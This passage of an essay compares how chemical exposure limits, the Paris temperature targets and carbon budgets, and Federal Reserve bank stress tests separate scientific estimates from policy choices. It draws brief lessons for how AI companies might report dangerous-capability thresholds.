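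EFSA and BfR disagreed mainly about what counts as harm. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) describes how EFSA relied on mouse studies in which very low exposure raised the number of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell. BfR objects in *Bisphenol A in everyday products* that nobody has established whether this change harms the animal or would occur in people. BfR used reduced sperm counts in adult rats instead. EFSA's choice is more cautious if the extra cells are an early sign of disease, but otherwise it greatly exaggerates the danger.

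The agencies also made different technical judgements. The UK's Committee on Toxicity lists disputes over which studies to include and from what period, how to analyse uncertainty, and how to convert an animal dose into a human one. It also reports that EFSA and BfR both accepted that their methods had led them to different conclusions. The choice of effect probably accounts for much of the gap, but the other judgements could each have widened or narrowed it.

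The Committee on Toxicity notes that average and heavy consumers of all ages exceed EFSA's value by two to three orders of magnitude. That implies intakes of very roughly 20 to 200 nanograms, which are alarming by EFSA's standard but acceptable by BfR's. EFSA's own figure rose from 0.04 nanograms in its draft to 0.2 in the final opinion.

When EFSA and another agency can't resolve a serious scientific disagreement, European law requires them to publish a joint document that sets out the contentious issues and the uncertainties in the data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also rejected EFSA's approach, and the two agencies' joint document explains this requirement and lets readers trace the dispute. AI companies don't have to publish such a document when they reach different verdicts on the same level of ability.

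### The science charade

Toxicology's documents can also hide choices. Wagner, a law professor, argued in 1995 that US agencies routinely exaggerated science's role in their standards to avoid answering for the policy choices in them. Wagner called this the "science charade."

EPA's 1979 limit for ozone in the air is the best-documented example. Agency scientists could not agree on a number, and the evidence was compatible with anything from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. The White House worried about the cost of a strict limit, while health advocates inside EPA wanted to stay at 0.08. EPA's head, Douglas Costle, settled on 0.12. The agency published 15 pages of mostly medical justification, but Costle later admitted in an interview that the choice "was a value judgment".

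Wagner argues that agencies do this because the courts reward it. Judges demand a detailed technical justification but seldom feel able to question the science in it. They are more likely to substitute their own view when an agency admits that it made a policy choice. An official who wants a rule to survive therefore has good reason to call it science. The Supreme Court strengthened this incentive in 1983 by writing that a court should be "at its most deferential" when reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science. Elliott (2021) thinks the Court probably meant this as a rebuke to one lower-court judge, but lower courts built a broad doctrine on it.

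The ozone case shows that officials sometimes did this deliberately, but not how often, and Wagner accepts that many took part without realising it. Wagner's milder remedy is for agencies to calculate two limits, one using only cautious assumptions and one using only lenient ones, and to publish the economic consequences of each. For the invented chemical, the public could then see how much of the 0.05 figure came from the rat data rather than from the assumptions.

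Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, accepts much of this but says agencies also commit the opposite abuse, exaggerating the limits of science to keep cautious defaults. Wagner had written that science could not settle whether a carcinogen has a safe dose. Conrad replies that research on how chemicals cause cancer increasingly can, and that models of how a substance moves through the body can replace the factor of 10 between animals and people with measured values. Conrad was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, whose members often benefit when data replace a cautious default. But the argument is sound within its scope, and Conrad agrees with Wagner that the level of risk to call "safe" is a policy choice. They disagree about the inference from animals to people, so the label "conventional" should be provisional.

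Coglianese and Marchant (2004), in *Shifting Sands*, agree with Wagner and go further. They examined EPA's 1997 limits for ozone and fine particles, neither of which appears to have a harmless level. Health evidence for such a pollutant supports lowering the limit all the way to zero, so it can't explain why EPA chose the limits it did. They found that EPA's reasons shifted even within the same round of rules. They partly blame the law, because the courts had read the Clean Air Act as forbidding EPA to consider cost when it sets these limits. An agency that may not mention one of its reasons will tend to rely on the others. Both had a stake in the dispute, having filed a brief in the Supreme Court case over the limits, and Marchant had represented the trucking industry at an earlier stage.

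*Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) suggests that an agency can disclose its judgements and still win in court. It examines all the court decisions on scientific challenges to EPA's national air quality standards. In the early cases, judges admitted that they had no framework for evaluating the science. EPA gradually began to state how it would weigh the evidence, and judges' review became more rigorous because they could check whether EPA had followed its own method. The air quality programme is one of the best-run in US regulation, so other agencies may not do as well.

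A recent dispute shows why judges need to look at an agency's process as well as the label on its decision. In 2025 EPA proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, relying partly on a few scientists the Secretary of Energy had picked to criticise mainstream climate research. *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) argues that agencies should have to earn deference. Judges would ask whether a decision requires expertise, whether the agency consulted the relevant experts, whether it had scientific reasons for departing from their advice, and whether outsiders can trace how it reached its conclusion.

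### What AI reports could borrow

A good toxicology file contains several things that AI risk reports usually lack. It gives the counts at every dose, so that others can fit a different curve, and the best estimate as well as the cautious bound. It also reports results at one common effect size for comparison and includes the reason for choosing the effect size used in the decision. An AI company could do the same by always publishing a 50% time horizon alongside the one for the success rate its threshold uses. Most usefully, the file lists each uncertainty factor separately, with a reason. An AI company that sets its alert threshold 15 points below the level it considers dangerous could say how many of those points allow for weak prompting, how many for the small number of runs and how many for improvements after release.

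The calculation can't be applied directly to AI, which has no agreed measure of dose. Tokens are the nearest equivalent in a hacking test, and an evaluator could estimate the token budget at which a model completes 10% of attacks. But that budget would measure how much computing an attacker needs, whereas a reference dose is the amount of a chemical a person can safely take in. The number of users, or the months a model has been available, would be closer to society's exposure, but nobody has plotted harm against either.

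AI also has no agreed equivalent of the response measured in a dose experiment. Liver damage in a rat is an injury, and toxicologists have to work out whether people would suffer it too. A model that takes over a simulated network has injured no one, and the harm it might do depends on who uses it and how well their targets defend themselves. Scientists can also study the same chemical for decades, whereas companies replace their models within months and attackers change their methods. Toxicologists can check a factor of 10 against chemicals for which they have both animal and human data. An AI company that divided its threshold by 100 would have no such data for checking whether the new threshold was too strict or still too lenient.

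## How climate science and climate policy share a temperature limit

A toxicology agency often both estimates a danger and sets the limit, but in climate policy separate bodies do these jobs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, assesses research on the risks of different amounts of warming, and governments negotiate how much warming to allow. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" (quoted in CICERO, 2017) and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Both limits are political choices that draw on science, though people often mistake them for scientific findings.

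### From a rule of thumb to a treaty

The economist William Nordhaus gave an early version of the number in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), observing that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. He measured warming from the average temperature of the 1970s, not from pre-industrial times, and did not propose 2 or 3 °C as the limit. He set the limit at a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which researchers then expected to cause 0.6 to 2.4 °C of warming. He called his method of choosing it "deeply unsatisfactory" and the results "rough guesses", and repeated the calculations with one stricter limit and one looser one. Forty years later, the IPCC's likely range for a doubling was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so the same limit would have allowed considerably more warming than Nordhaus thought.

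*History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the target to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s onwards, including a "traffic light" system for managing climate risks. In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. The European Union's Council of Ministers adopted 2 °C in 1996. According to The Conversation's *Why is climate change's 2 degrees Celsius of warming limit so important?*, the reasoning was still close to Nordhaus's: to stay within what the world had experienced in the fairly recent geological past. Scientists can estimate past temperatures, but whether people should stay within that range is a separate question. People today have better technology for coping with a changed climate than their ancestors had, but there are also far more of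 them to feed.

In 2009 the leaders who negotiated the Copenhagen Accord referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, but scientists had no such agreed view. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) states that "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". It describes 2 °C as a political consensus about what policymakers considered achievable and tolerable. *2°C* (2011), a history of the target, describes it as the most readable formulation open to negotiators, and also the vaguest and least directly binding. According to the MIT Climate Portal, governments formally wrote both 2 °C and 1.5 °C into the Cancun Agreements of 2010. NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* quotes a paper that endorsed the target but observed that policymakers had treated it as a scientific result and scientists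 had treated it as a political issue.

Scientists came closest to recommending a limit in the Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of meetings with government delegates between 2013 and 2015. Knutti and colleagues report that the dialogue concluded that the idea of 2 °C as a safe "guardrail" was inadequate, and that governments should treat 2 °C as a defence line, with less warming preferable. By then, more than a hundred countries already supported 1.5 °C, and in Paris governments adopted wording that included both numbers.

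Some scientists think the evidence supports the Paris limits more strongly than this history suggests. In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) defend the limits as a fair reflection of the science. Knutti and colleagues accept that some local systems have clear thresholds, but find little evidence of a single one for the whole planet. Very hot days, for example, become about 6 times as common with 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2 °C. This steep rise is a good reason to prefer less warming, but it has no sudden jump at 2 °C or anywhere else. The evidence can therefore make a limit of 1.5 to 2 °C reasonable without identifying a specific point in that range.

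### The IPCC's rule and its risk diagrams

Under the IPCC's own rule, its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The IPCC may therefore estimate the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming but may not recommend either as a limit.

Its best-known risk diagrams, nicknamed "burning embers", follow this rule by using colour gradients instead of a line. The 2014 version has five bars, for threatened ecosystems and cultures, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large-scale events such as the loss of an ice sheet. Each bar changes colour as the temperature rises, from undetectable additional risk through moderate and high to very high. A government can use the bars to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

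The diagrams are less neutral than they look, because no instrument can measure whether a risk is "high". Experts review the research on impacts and judge the temperatures at which the risk moves from one category to the next. Two groups of experts could agree on how much coral would die at each temperature and still place the change to "high" half a degree apart, because they disagree about how bad the loss would be. A gradient makes that disagreement less visible than a line would. An AI company that replaced its threshold with a coloured scale would have the same problem and need to record who placed the colours and why.

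Governments also take part in the reporting. Their delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, although the scientists must confirm that the wording is consistent with the full report. Before the writing begins, governments help decide what a report will cover. The IPCC's member governments approved the outline of the 2021 science report in September 2017, five months before its authors were selected (JAMSTEC, 2021). The IPCC wrote its 2018 report on 1.5 °C because the parties to the UN climate convention invited it to.

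Governments help decide which questions the IPCC answers and which findings its most widely read pages emphasise, but this does not let them change a temperature record or a model result. The IPCC can fairly claim to be neutral in the sense that it does not choose the limit, but its reports do contain value judgements.

### The carbon budget

The carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The concept works because warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, whenever and wherever they emitted it. Calculating the budget requires first choosing a temperature limit and a probability of staying within it, although countdown clocks and news reports often present the budget as a physical quantity, like the fuel in a tank.

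Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, update the IPCC's estimate every year. In simplified form, their calculation is

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other pollutants) ÷ warming per tonne − adjustments

For a limit of 1.5 °C, they put human-caused warming so far at 1.24 °C, the average for 2016 to 2025, and allow 0.10 °C for pollutants other than carbon dioxide. Their median estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45 °C. The first part of the calculation is then

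(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

This figure counts emissions from the middle of the decade, so the calculation subtracts the 213 billion tonnes that people emitted between then and the end of 2025. It also subtracts 7 billion tonnes for effects such as thawing permafrost. The published result is 130 billion tonnes, slightly less than these rounded inputs give.

Governments chose the 1.5°C limit. The 1.24 and the 0.45 are scientific estimates, but using the median of 0.45 means accepting a 50% chance of passing the limit. Someone who wants better odds has to assume that each tonne causes more warming. The 0.10 depends partly on future policy, because it assumes that the world cuts methane emissions by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how well governments control such pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more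 than the 130 billion tonnes remaining.

The table compares the IPCC's 2021 figures with the latest ones from Forster and colleagues, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 2021 figures are as given by Gieseke and Meinshausen, in *Carbon Budget*, and in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *What is left in the global carbon budget?*.

| Limit | Chance of staying below it | IPCC, from the start of 2020 | Forster and colleagues, from the start of 2026 |
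|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 33% | 650 | 210 |
| 1.5 °C | 50% | 500 | 130 |
| 1.5 °C | 67% | 400 | 80 |
| 1.5 °C | 83% | 300 | 30 |
| 2 °C | 33% | 1,700 | 1,310 |
| 2 °C | 50% | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| 2 °C | 67% | 1,150 | 860 |
| 2 °C | 83% | 900 | 690 |

At emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year, roughly the current rate, the IPCC's budgets would have lasted between 7 and 40 years. The budgets all rest on the same scientific evidence and differ only because they use different limits and probabilities. Publishing all of them lets readers choose the limit and probability themselves. An AI company could similarly show its verdict on a model under several thresholds and standards of proof.

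The percentages cover only uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide as people emit it. When Forster and colleagues include other uncertainties, such as how much warming past emissions have yet to cause, some of the budgets for low limits and high probabilities become negative.

Between the two sets of estimates, the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C fell by 370 billion tonnes. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion tonnes of the fall to emissions in those six years. Better models removed about another 100 billion, mainly because they give more weight to the warming that will appear as the air loses pollution particles that reflect sunlight. Most of the rest came from a higher estimate of warming so far. Revisions can also raise the budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) notes that the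 130 billion figure did not change from the previous year, although people had emitted another 42 billion tonnes, because estimated warming had risen less than expected.

In the most recent estimate, from 10 November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions. The budget has not grown, even though this figure is higher than the June one from Forster and colleagues. The Global Carbon Project's estimates were already the higher of the two, since its previous edition gave 170 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). Changes in the budget are therefore best tracked within one series. The project expects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, more than the 30 billion that would have left an 83%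 chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

### Whether the world has passed 1.5 °C

The Paris Agreement refers to "pre-industrial levels" without giving dates for them, and it does not specify how many years of temperatures to average. Whether the world has passed 1.5 °C depends on these measurement conventions.

| Measure | Warming above 1850–1900 | Past 1.5 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature in 2024 | Just over 1.5 °C | Yes |
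| Observed temperature in 2025 | 1.39 °C | No |
| Human-caused warming in 2025 | 1.37 °C | No |
| Observed average for 2016–2025 | 1.26 °C | No |

Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* attributes the high observed temperature in 2024 to El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, and to unusually warm water in the North Atlantic. Human-caused warming that year was 1.36 °C. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* reports that the observed temperature fell in 2025 while human-caused warming kept rising.

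Climate scientists generally interpret the Paris limits as applying to long-term warming without these natural swings. Otherwise, the world could pass the limit one year and drop back below it the next, even though the long-term trend had not changed. But if warming passes 1.5 °C in 2030, a 20-year average centred on that year will not be complete until about 2040. Forster and colleagues avoid this wait by estimating how much of the current warming is due to human activity. They put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C, rising by 0.27 °C per decade, and expect it to reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

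The choice of 1850 to 1900 as the base period is practical. Knutti and colleagues point out that the IPCC has used 1750 as its pre-industrial date, but thermometer records of global temperature begin only around 1850. If people had already warmed the planet slightly by then, measuring from the later period leaves out that warming. The choice is also politically sensitive, because it affects how much blame each country bears for past emissions.

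A larger gap is that the Paris Agreement has no decision rule specifying what governments must do once warming passes 1.5 °C. Knutti and colleagues noted before Paris that it was unclear whether a temperature target was a ceiling that the world must never pass or a long-term goal that it could overshoot and return to. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme calls a temporary breach "inevitable", which makes the question urgent. If overshoot is allowed, a government can miss the limit and still claim to be pursuing it, as long as it expects someone to remove enough carbon dioxide from the air later.

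### "Twelve years left"

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines soon announced that the world had 12 years to prevent a climate catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the 12-year figure to the early end of the IPCC's range, which ran from 12 to 34 years. The headlines left out the rest of that range and presented the date when warming might reach a political limit as the date when catastrophe would become unavoidable.

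Asayama and colleagues describe how this happened in stages. Governments first aimed to avoid "dangerous" climate change. Politicians and scientists translated that aim into a temperature, and scientists translated the temperature into a carbon budget. People then divided the budget by yearly emissions to get a deadline. Each step made the number easier to grasp but obscured its origin in a political choice.

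They give several reasons to avoid deadlines. Governments under pressure may extend a deadline instead of meeting it, for instance by redefining the budget to allow overshoot. They may also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight while emissions continued. Talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian measures. And if the date passes without a visible disaster, people may stop trusting climate scientists. This last worry has a precedent. According to Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), seven prominent figures wrote in 2017 that the world had three years to safeguard the climate. They warned that if emissions did not start to fall after 2020, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable".

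These are plausible dangers, but Asayama and colleagues do not measure how often they occur, and they acknowledge that the deadline may have helped create a sense of urgency. The year 2030 also had a better basis than the headlines suggested. In the 2018 report's scenarios for staying at or close to 1.5 °C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, therefore call the deadline both wrong and right. The early end of the IPCC's range has since become the best estimate of when warming will reach 1.5 °C, but 2030 is still not a sudden threshold.

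Asayama and colleagues want the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly, though they accept that activists may then accuse it of being too political. That objection is weak when applied to factual corrections, because the IPCC can say that a range of 12 to 34 years does not mean 12 years, and that 1.5 °C is not a point of no return, without telling any government what to do.

### What a shared number achieves

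Knutti and colleagues deny that science produced the 2 °C limit, but they still consider it useful as a "focal point". They compare it to a single speed limit on all roads, which no one could derive from physics but works because everyone knows it. A shared limit also lets governments judge their combined efforts. In 2012, governments formally noted "with grave concern" the gap between the cuts they had pledged and those needed to stay below 2 °C, which they could not have measured without agreeing on a limit.

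Critics doubt that one number is the best way to coordinate policy. *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) argues for several goals that reflect different aspects of the problem, with indicators tied to what governments and firms can deliver. No government controls the global temperature, so none is clearly at fault when it rises. It would be easier to hold a country to a target for its emissions or its number of coal plants.

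The record since then does not show whether the shared limit slowed emissions, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Knutti and colleagues judged in 2016 that the target had failed to trigger the necessary cuts, and total emissions are heading for a record in 2026. But Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain some of the slowdown.

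In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the court treated 1.5 °C as the "primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement and found that states must make "adequate contributions" to achieving it. The opinion does not bind governments, but people can rely on its reasoning in other courts. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* interprets the opinion as confirming that the 1.5 °C target is legally binding.

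The court based the goal's status on decisions since 2015 in which the parties to the Paris Agreement strengthened their commitment to 1.5 °C, not on a finding that 1.5 °C is safe. According to IISD, the court noted that even this much warming is not considered safe for most nations and ecosystems. Governments could give an AI threshold legal authority in the same way, by agreeing on it openly, before anyone had shown exactly where the danger begins.

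## How bank stress tests separate projected losses from required capital

Climate policy leaves estimates to scientists and decisions to governments, but in banking one supervisor often does both. It estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and decides how much capital the bank must have. Outsiders can still tell the estimate from the decision if the supervisor publishes the estimate and then applies a written formula to it.

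A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. It belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Supervisors mainly watch the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is the bank's best-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The weights are conventions, and the standard US rules set them at 0% for cash, 50% for a typical mortgage and 100% for a loan to a company.

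### From an invented recession to a requirement

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests large banks every year. The procedure, which the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026) outlines, goes roughly like this:

1. Fed staff invent a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, property prices, share prices and interest rates.
2. They feed this scenario and each bank's own data into the Fed's models, which project the bank's revenue and losses.
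3. From these they calculate the bank's capital ratio over the next nine quarters.
4. They take the largest fall in the ratio and convert it into a capital buffer.

The third step produces a path, and at that point no bank has passed or failed anything.

Suppose a bank has $12.5 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.5%. By the worst quarter of the invented recession it has earned $5 billion before losses and lost $8.2 billion. Leaving aside tax and any change in its assets, it has $9.3 billion of capital left, a ratio of 9.3%. The Fed then calculates

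stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5 and (starting ratio − lowest ratio + dividends)

The projection assumes that the bank pays its ordinary shareholders nothing, so the formula adds four quarters of planned dividends. If these are worth 0.4% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is

12.5 − 9.3 + 0.4 = 3.6 percentage points

The buffer goes on top of a 4.5% minimum, so the bank must have a ratio of at least 8.1%. The largest and most complex banks also have a surcharge. FindKnowDo's *FRB Releases Large Bank Capital Requirements* reports total requirements ranging from 7.0% to 16.0%, effective October 2025.

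| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ratio | 12.5% | Measured, under accounting rules and chosen risk weights |
| Recession scenario | Unemployment, prices and interest rates | Chosen by the Fed |
| Lowest ratio | 9.3% | Projected, given the scenario and the models |
| Dividends | 0.4 points | Planned by the bank; the Fed chose to count four quarters |
| Floor for the buffer | 2.5 points | Chosen |
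| Stress capital buffer | 3.6 points | Calculated from all of the above |
| Minimum ratio | 4.5% | Chosen |
| Total requirement | 8.1% | Calculated |

Anyone who disagrees with one of the choices can change it and recalculate the requirement. A harsher recession that pushed the ratio down to 8.3% would raise the requirement to 9.1%. In a milder recession with a low point of 11.3%, the fall plus dividends would be only 1.6 points, so the floor would apply and the requirement would be 7.0%.

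Two comparisons in the calculation are easy to confuse. The projected low point of 9.3% has to stay above the 4.5% minimum, while the bank's actual ratio, 12.5% today, has to stay above 8.1%. The buffer is meant to be used up in a real recession, but a bank that falls short of its full requirement faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains.

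### The 2026 results

The latest test covered 32 banks. The scenario included a 58% fall in share prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the banks would lose $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans. They would earn $719 billion before losses, enough to leave them with a small pre-tax profit over the nine quarters. Their combined capital ratio would still dip during that period.

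| Bank | Start | Lowest | End | Largest fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 10.5% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 0.8 |
| Fifth Third | 10.8% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4.5 |
| PNC | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.7% | 0.3 |
| All 32 banks | 12.8% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 1.6 |

American Express and Fifth Third have the same low point, but American Express has more than recovered by the end and Fifth Third has not recovered at all. Someone who saw only the low points would think the two banks were equally resilient.

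First Citizens had the lowest ratio of any bank, 6.7%. That is above the 4.5% minimum but below 7.0%, the smallest total requirement any of these banks can have. A reader who compared 6.7% with 7.0% would wrongly conclude that First Citizens had failed.

If the Fed had set new buffers from these results, many banks would have received the 2.5% floor, which was chosen years ago, rather than a buffer based on the models' projections. The ratio fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks. Adding planned dividends would lift some of them above the floor, but to exceed it, PNC would need to plan dividends worth more than 2.2% of its risk-weighted assets.

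The Federal Reserve (2026) said the test confirmed that large banks were "well positioned to weather a severe recession". This is a reasonable summary for the recession the Fed designed, but a different recession could hurt different banks. The breakdown in the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* also gives little support for concluding that the banks had become safer, even though the combined fall of 1.6 points was smaller than the 1.8 points of 2025. Larger provisions for bad loans made the fall 0.2 points worse than the year before, and the biggest improvement, 0.5 points, came from net interest income, the difference between the interest banks receive and the interest they pay. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* attributes the good result to the interest rates in the scenario, not to better loans. If so, the banks did better partly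 because the Fed chose a recession with interest rates that were easier on them.

The models can also affect the result. The Fed acknowledged that the small fall in 2025 partly reflected "unintended volatility" in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). A year-to-year change may therefore come from the banks, the scenario or the models, and a report needs a breakdown to show which.

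### With and without a pass mark

Supervisors have tried several ways of presenting these results.

| Test | Stated line | What happened below it |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | 6% tier 1 capital, including 4% common equity | The bank had six months to raise the missing capital, with the government as a backstop |
| EU, 2010 | 6% tier 1 capital | The bank failed, and its national supervisor asked for more capital |
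| EU, 2011 | 5% core tier 1 capital | The bank failed, and its national supervisor asked for more capital |
| EU, since 2016 | None | Supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital to ask for |
| UK, since 2014 | A "hurdle rate", at first 4.5% for every bank and later different for each | The bank has to strengthen its capital if it has not already done so |

(Tier 1 is a broader class of capital than common equity, and core tier 1 was a forerunner of CET1, so the percentages are not directly comparable.)

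The US government ran its first stress test during the financial crisis. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor, calls it "an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence" in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). The Fed told 19 banks how much capital they would need to get through a worse recession and still meet the two targets at the end of 2010. Ten fell short, by a total of about $75 billion. The announcement calmed investors, and the targets probably helped because they replaced a vague fear about the banks with a dollar amount. But the Fed also published each bank's projected losses by type of loan, and the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that banks could not raise privately, so nobody can say how much the targets would have achieved on their own.

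The recession in that test was meant to be worse than expected, but its unemployment rate averaged 8.9% for 2009, below the actual average of 9.3%. Supervisors choose how severe a scenario is, and even a scenario for the current year can turn out to be too mild.

Europe's tests had clear pass marks and did much worse. In July 2010, 84 of 91 banks passed, including Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. By November, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011, the Irish central bank ran its own test with outside estimates of loan losses and found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion of capital. The European test had underestimated what the banks would lose on property. It had also counted losses on government bonds only in banks' trading books, although banks held most of the bonds elsewhere.

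Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test easily, with a projected ratio of about 10% against a pass mark of 5%. It would have passed even if the mark had been 9%. Three months later the French and Belgian governments had to break it up. The bank had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and it collapsed when lenders stopped renewing that borrowing. The test measured capital, not access to funding, so Dexia's high ratio did not reflect this risk.

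The 2011 test's great advantage over its predecessor was the data it made public. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinated the test, published thousands of figures on each bank, including its holdings of each government's bonds. Analysts who thought the official assumptions about Greek debt were too optimistic could substitute their own. The EBA later asked banks for a 9% capital ratio with government bonds counted at market prices, and by December the shortfall it reported had risen from €2.5 billion to about €115 billion. Because the agency changed both the threshold and a measurement convention, the two totals alone do not show how much each change contributed.

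Since 2016 the EBA has published stress test results without a pass mark. That year's results projected a capital ratio below zero for Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank, so the problem was clear without one. The Italian state rescued the bank in 2017. Supervisors now use the results in their yearly review of each bank, as one of several reasons for asking it to hold more capital. This avoids declaring a bank safe because it cleared one number in one scenario. Removing the pass mark separated the measurement from the threshold, but supervisors still have to decide how much capital is enough, and they do so less publicly. The European Central Bank, for example, publishes the binding requirements it adds for individual banks but generally not the further guidance it bases on the stress test.

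The Bank of England kept using hurdle rates but lowered them when the measurement changed. New accounting rules in 2018 made banks recognise expected loan losses earlier, which lowered their projected capital ratios in a recession even if they eventually lost the same amount. If the Bank had left the hurdle rates alone, the accounting change would have made the test stricter even though nobody had decided to make it so.

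### Should banks see the test in advance?

For years the Fed published its scenarios only once they were final and described its models only in general terms. Banks complained that they couldn't check or predict a requirement worth billions of dollars. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on major changes, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*, the two sides told a court in May 2025 that they would pause the case while the Fed prepared to disclose its models.

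The Fed published the models and the proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also proposes a regular process for comments. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Fed would have to seek comment before making a "material" change to a model, defined as one that moves any one bank's projected ratio by at least 0.20 points or the average by at least 0.10. These cut-offs are also policy choices. Three successive changes that each lowered one bank's ratio by 0.15 points could lower it by 0.45 in total without any of them meeting the single-bank cut-off.

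Supporters of disclosure argue that it makes the Fed more accountable. In a statement the Federal Reserve (2025) published with the proposals, a board member predicts that openness will give people confidence that the test is fair and help the Fed improve its models. The second prediction is plausible, because outside experts might have caught the 2025 model volatility earlier. Banks wanted the Fed to disclose more. ABA Banking Journal quotes their complaint that the Fed would have "inordinate discretion" without having to explain its design choices each year. Banks have an interest in lower requirements, but their request is reasonable, because outsiders who see only the scenario still have to guess why the Fed chose it.

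Barr voted against the proposals. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), he warned that banks would find it easier to game the tests, and would manage themselves to suit the Fed's models instead of investing in their own risk management. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Banking Dive, also objected, saying, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." To see how a bank could game the test, suppose the published model projects losses of 6% on one kind of loan and 9% on another, when both would really lose 8%. A bank that moves $10 billion from the second kind to the first cuts its projected losses by $300 million but is no safer. If many banks do the same, they all end up exposed to the same error in the model.

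The 2026 test gave banks an opening of this kind. They saw the proposed scenario on 24 October 2025, and the Fed tested balance sheets as of the end of December, so banks had about two months to rearrange theirs. A supervisor can prevent this by testing balance sheets from before the scenario came out. That fix doesn't work once banks know the models, which stay in use for years. Firms in other industries cluster just below known regulatory thresholds, so Barr's worry is serious, though neither side has shown how much banks would gain from knowing the models.

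Some evidence soon supported Barr's other objection, that public comment would make the tests stagnate. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that in February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. The Fed therefore had new measurements in June but did not use them to update the buffers that year. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from "the proposal to freeze banks' stress capital buffers at outdated levels". One delay during a change of system doesn't prove that the tests will always be slow.

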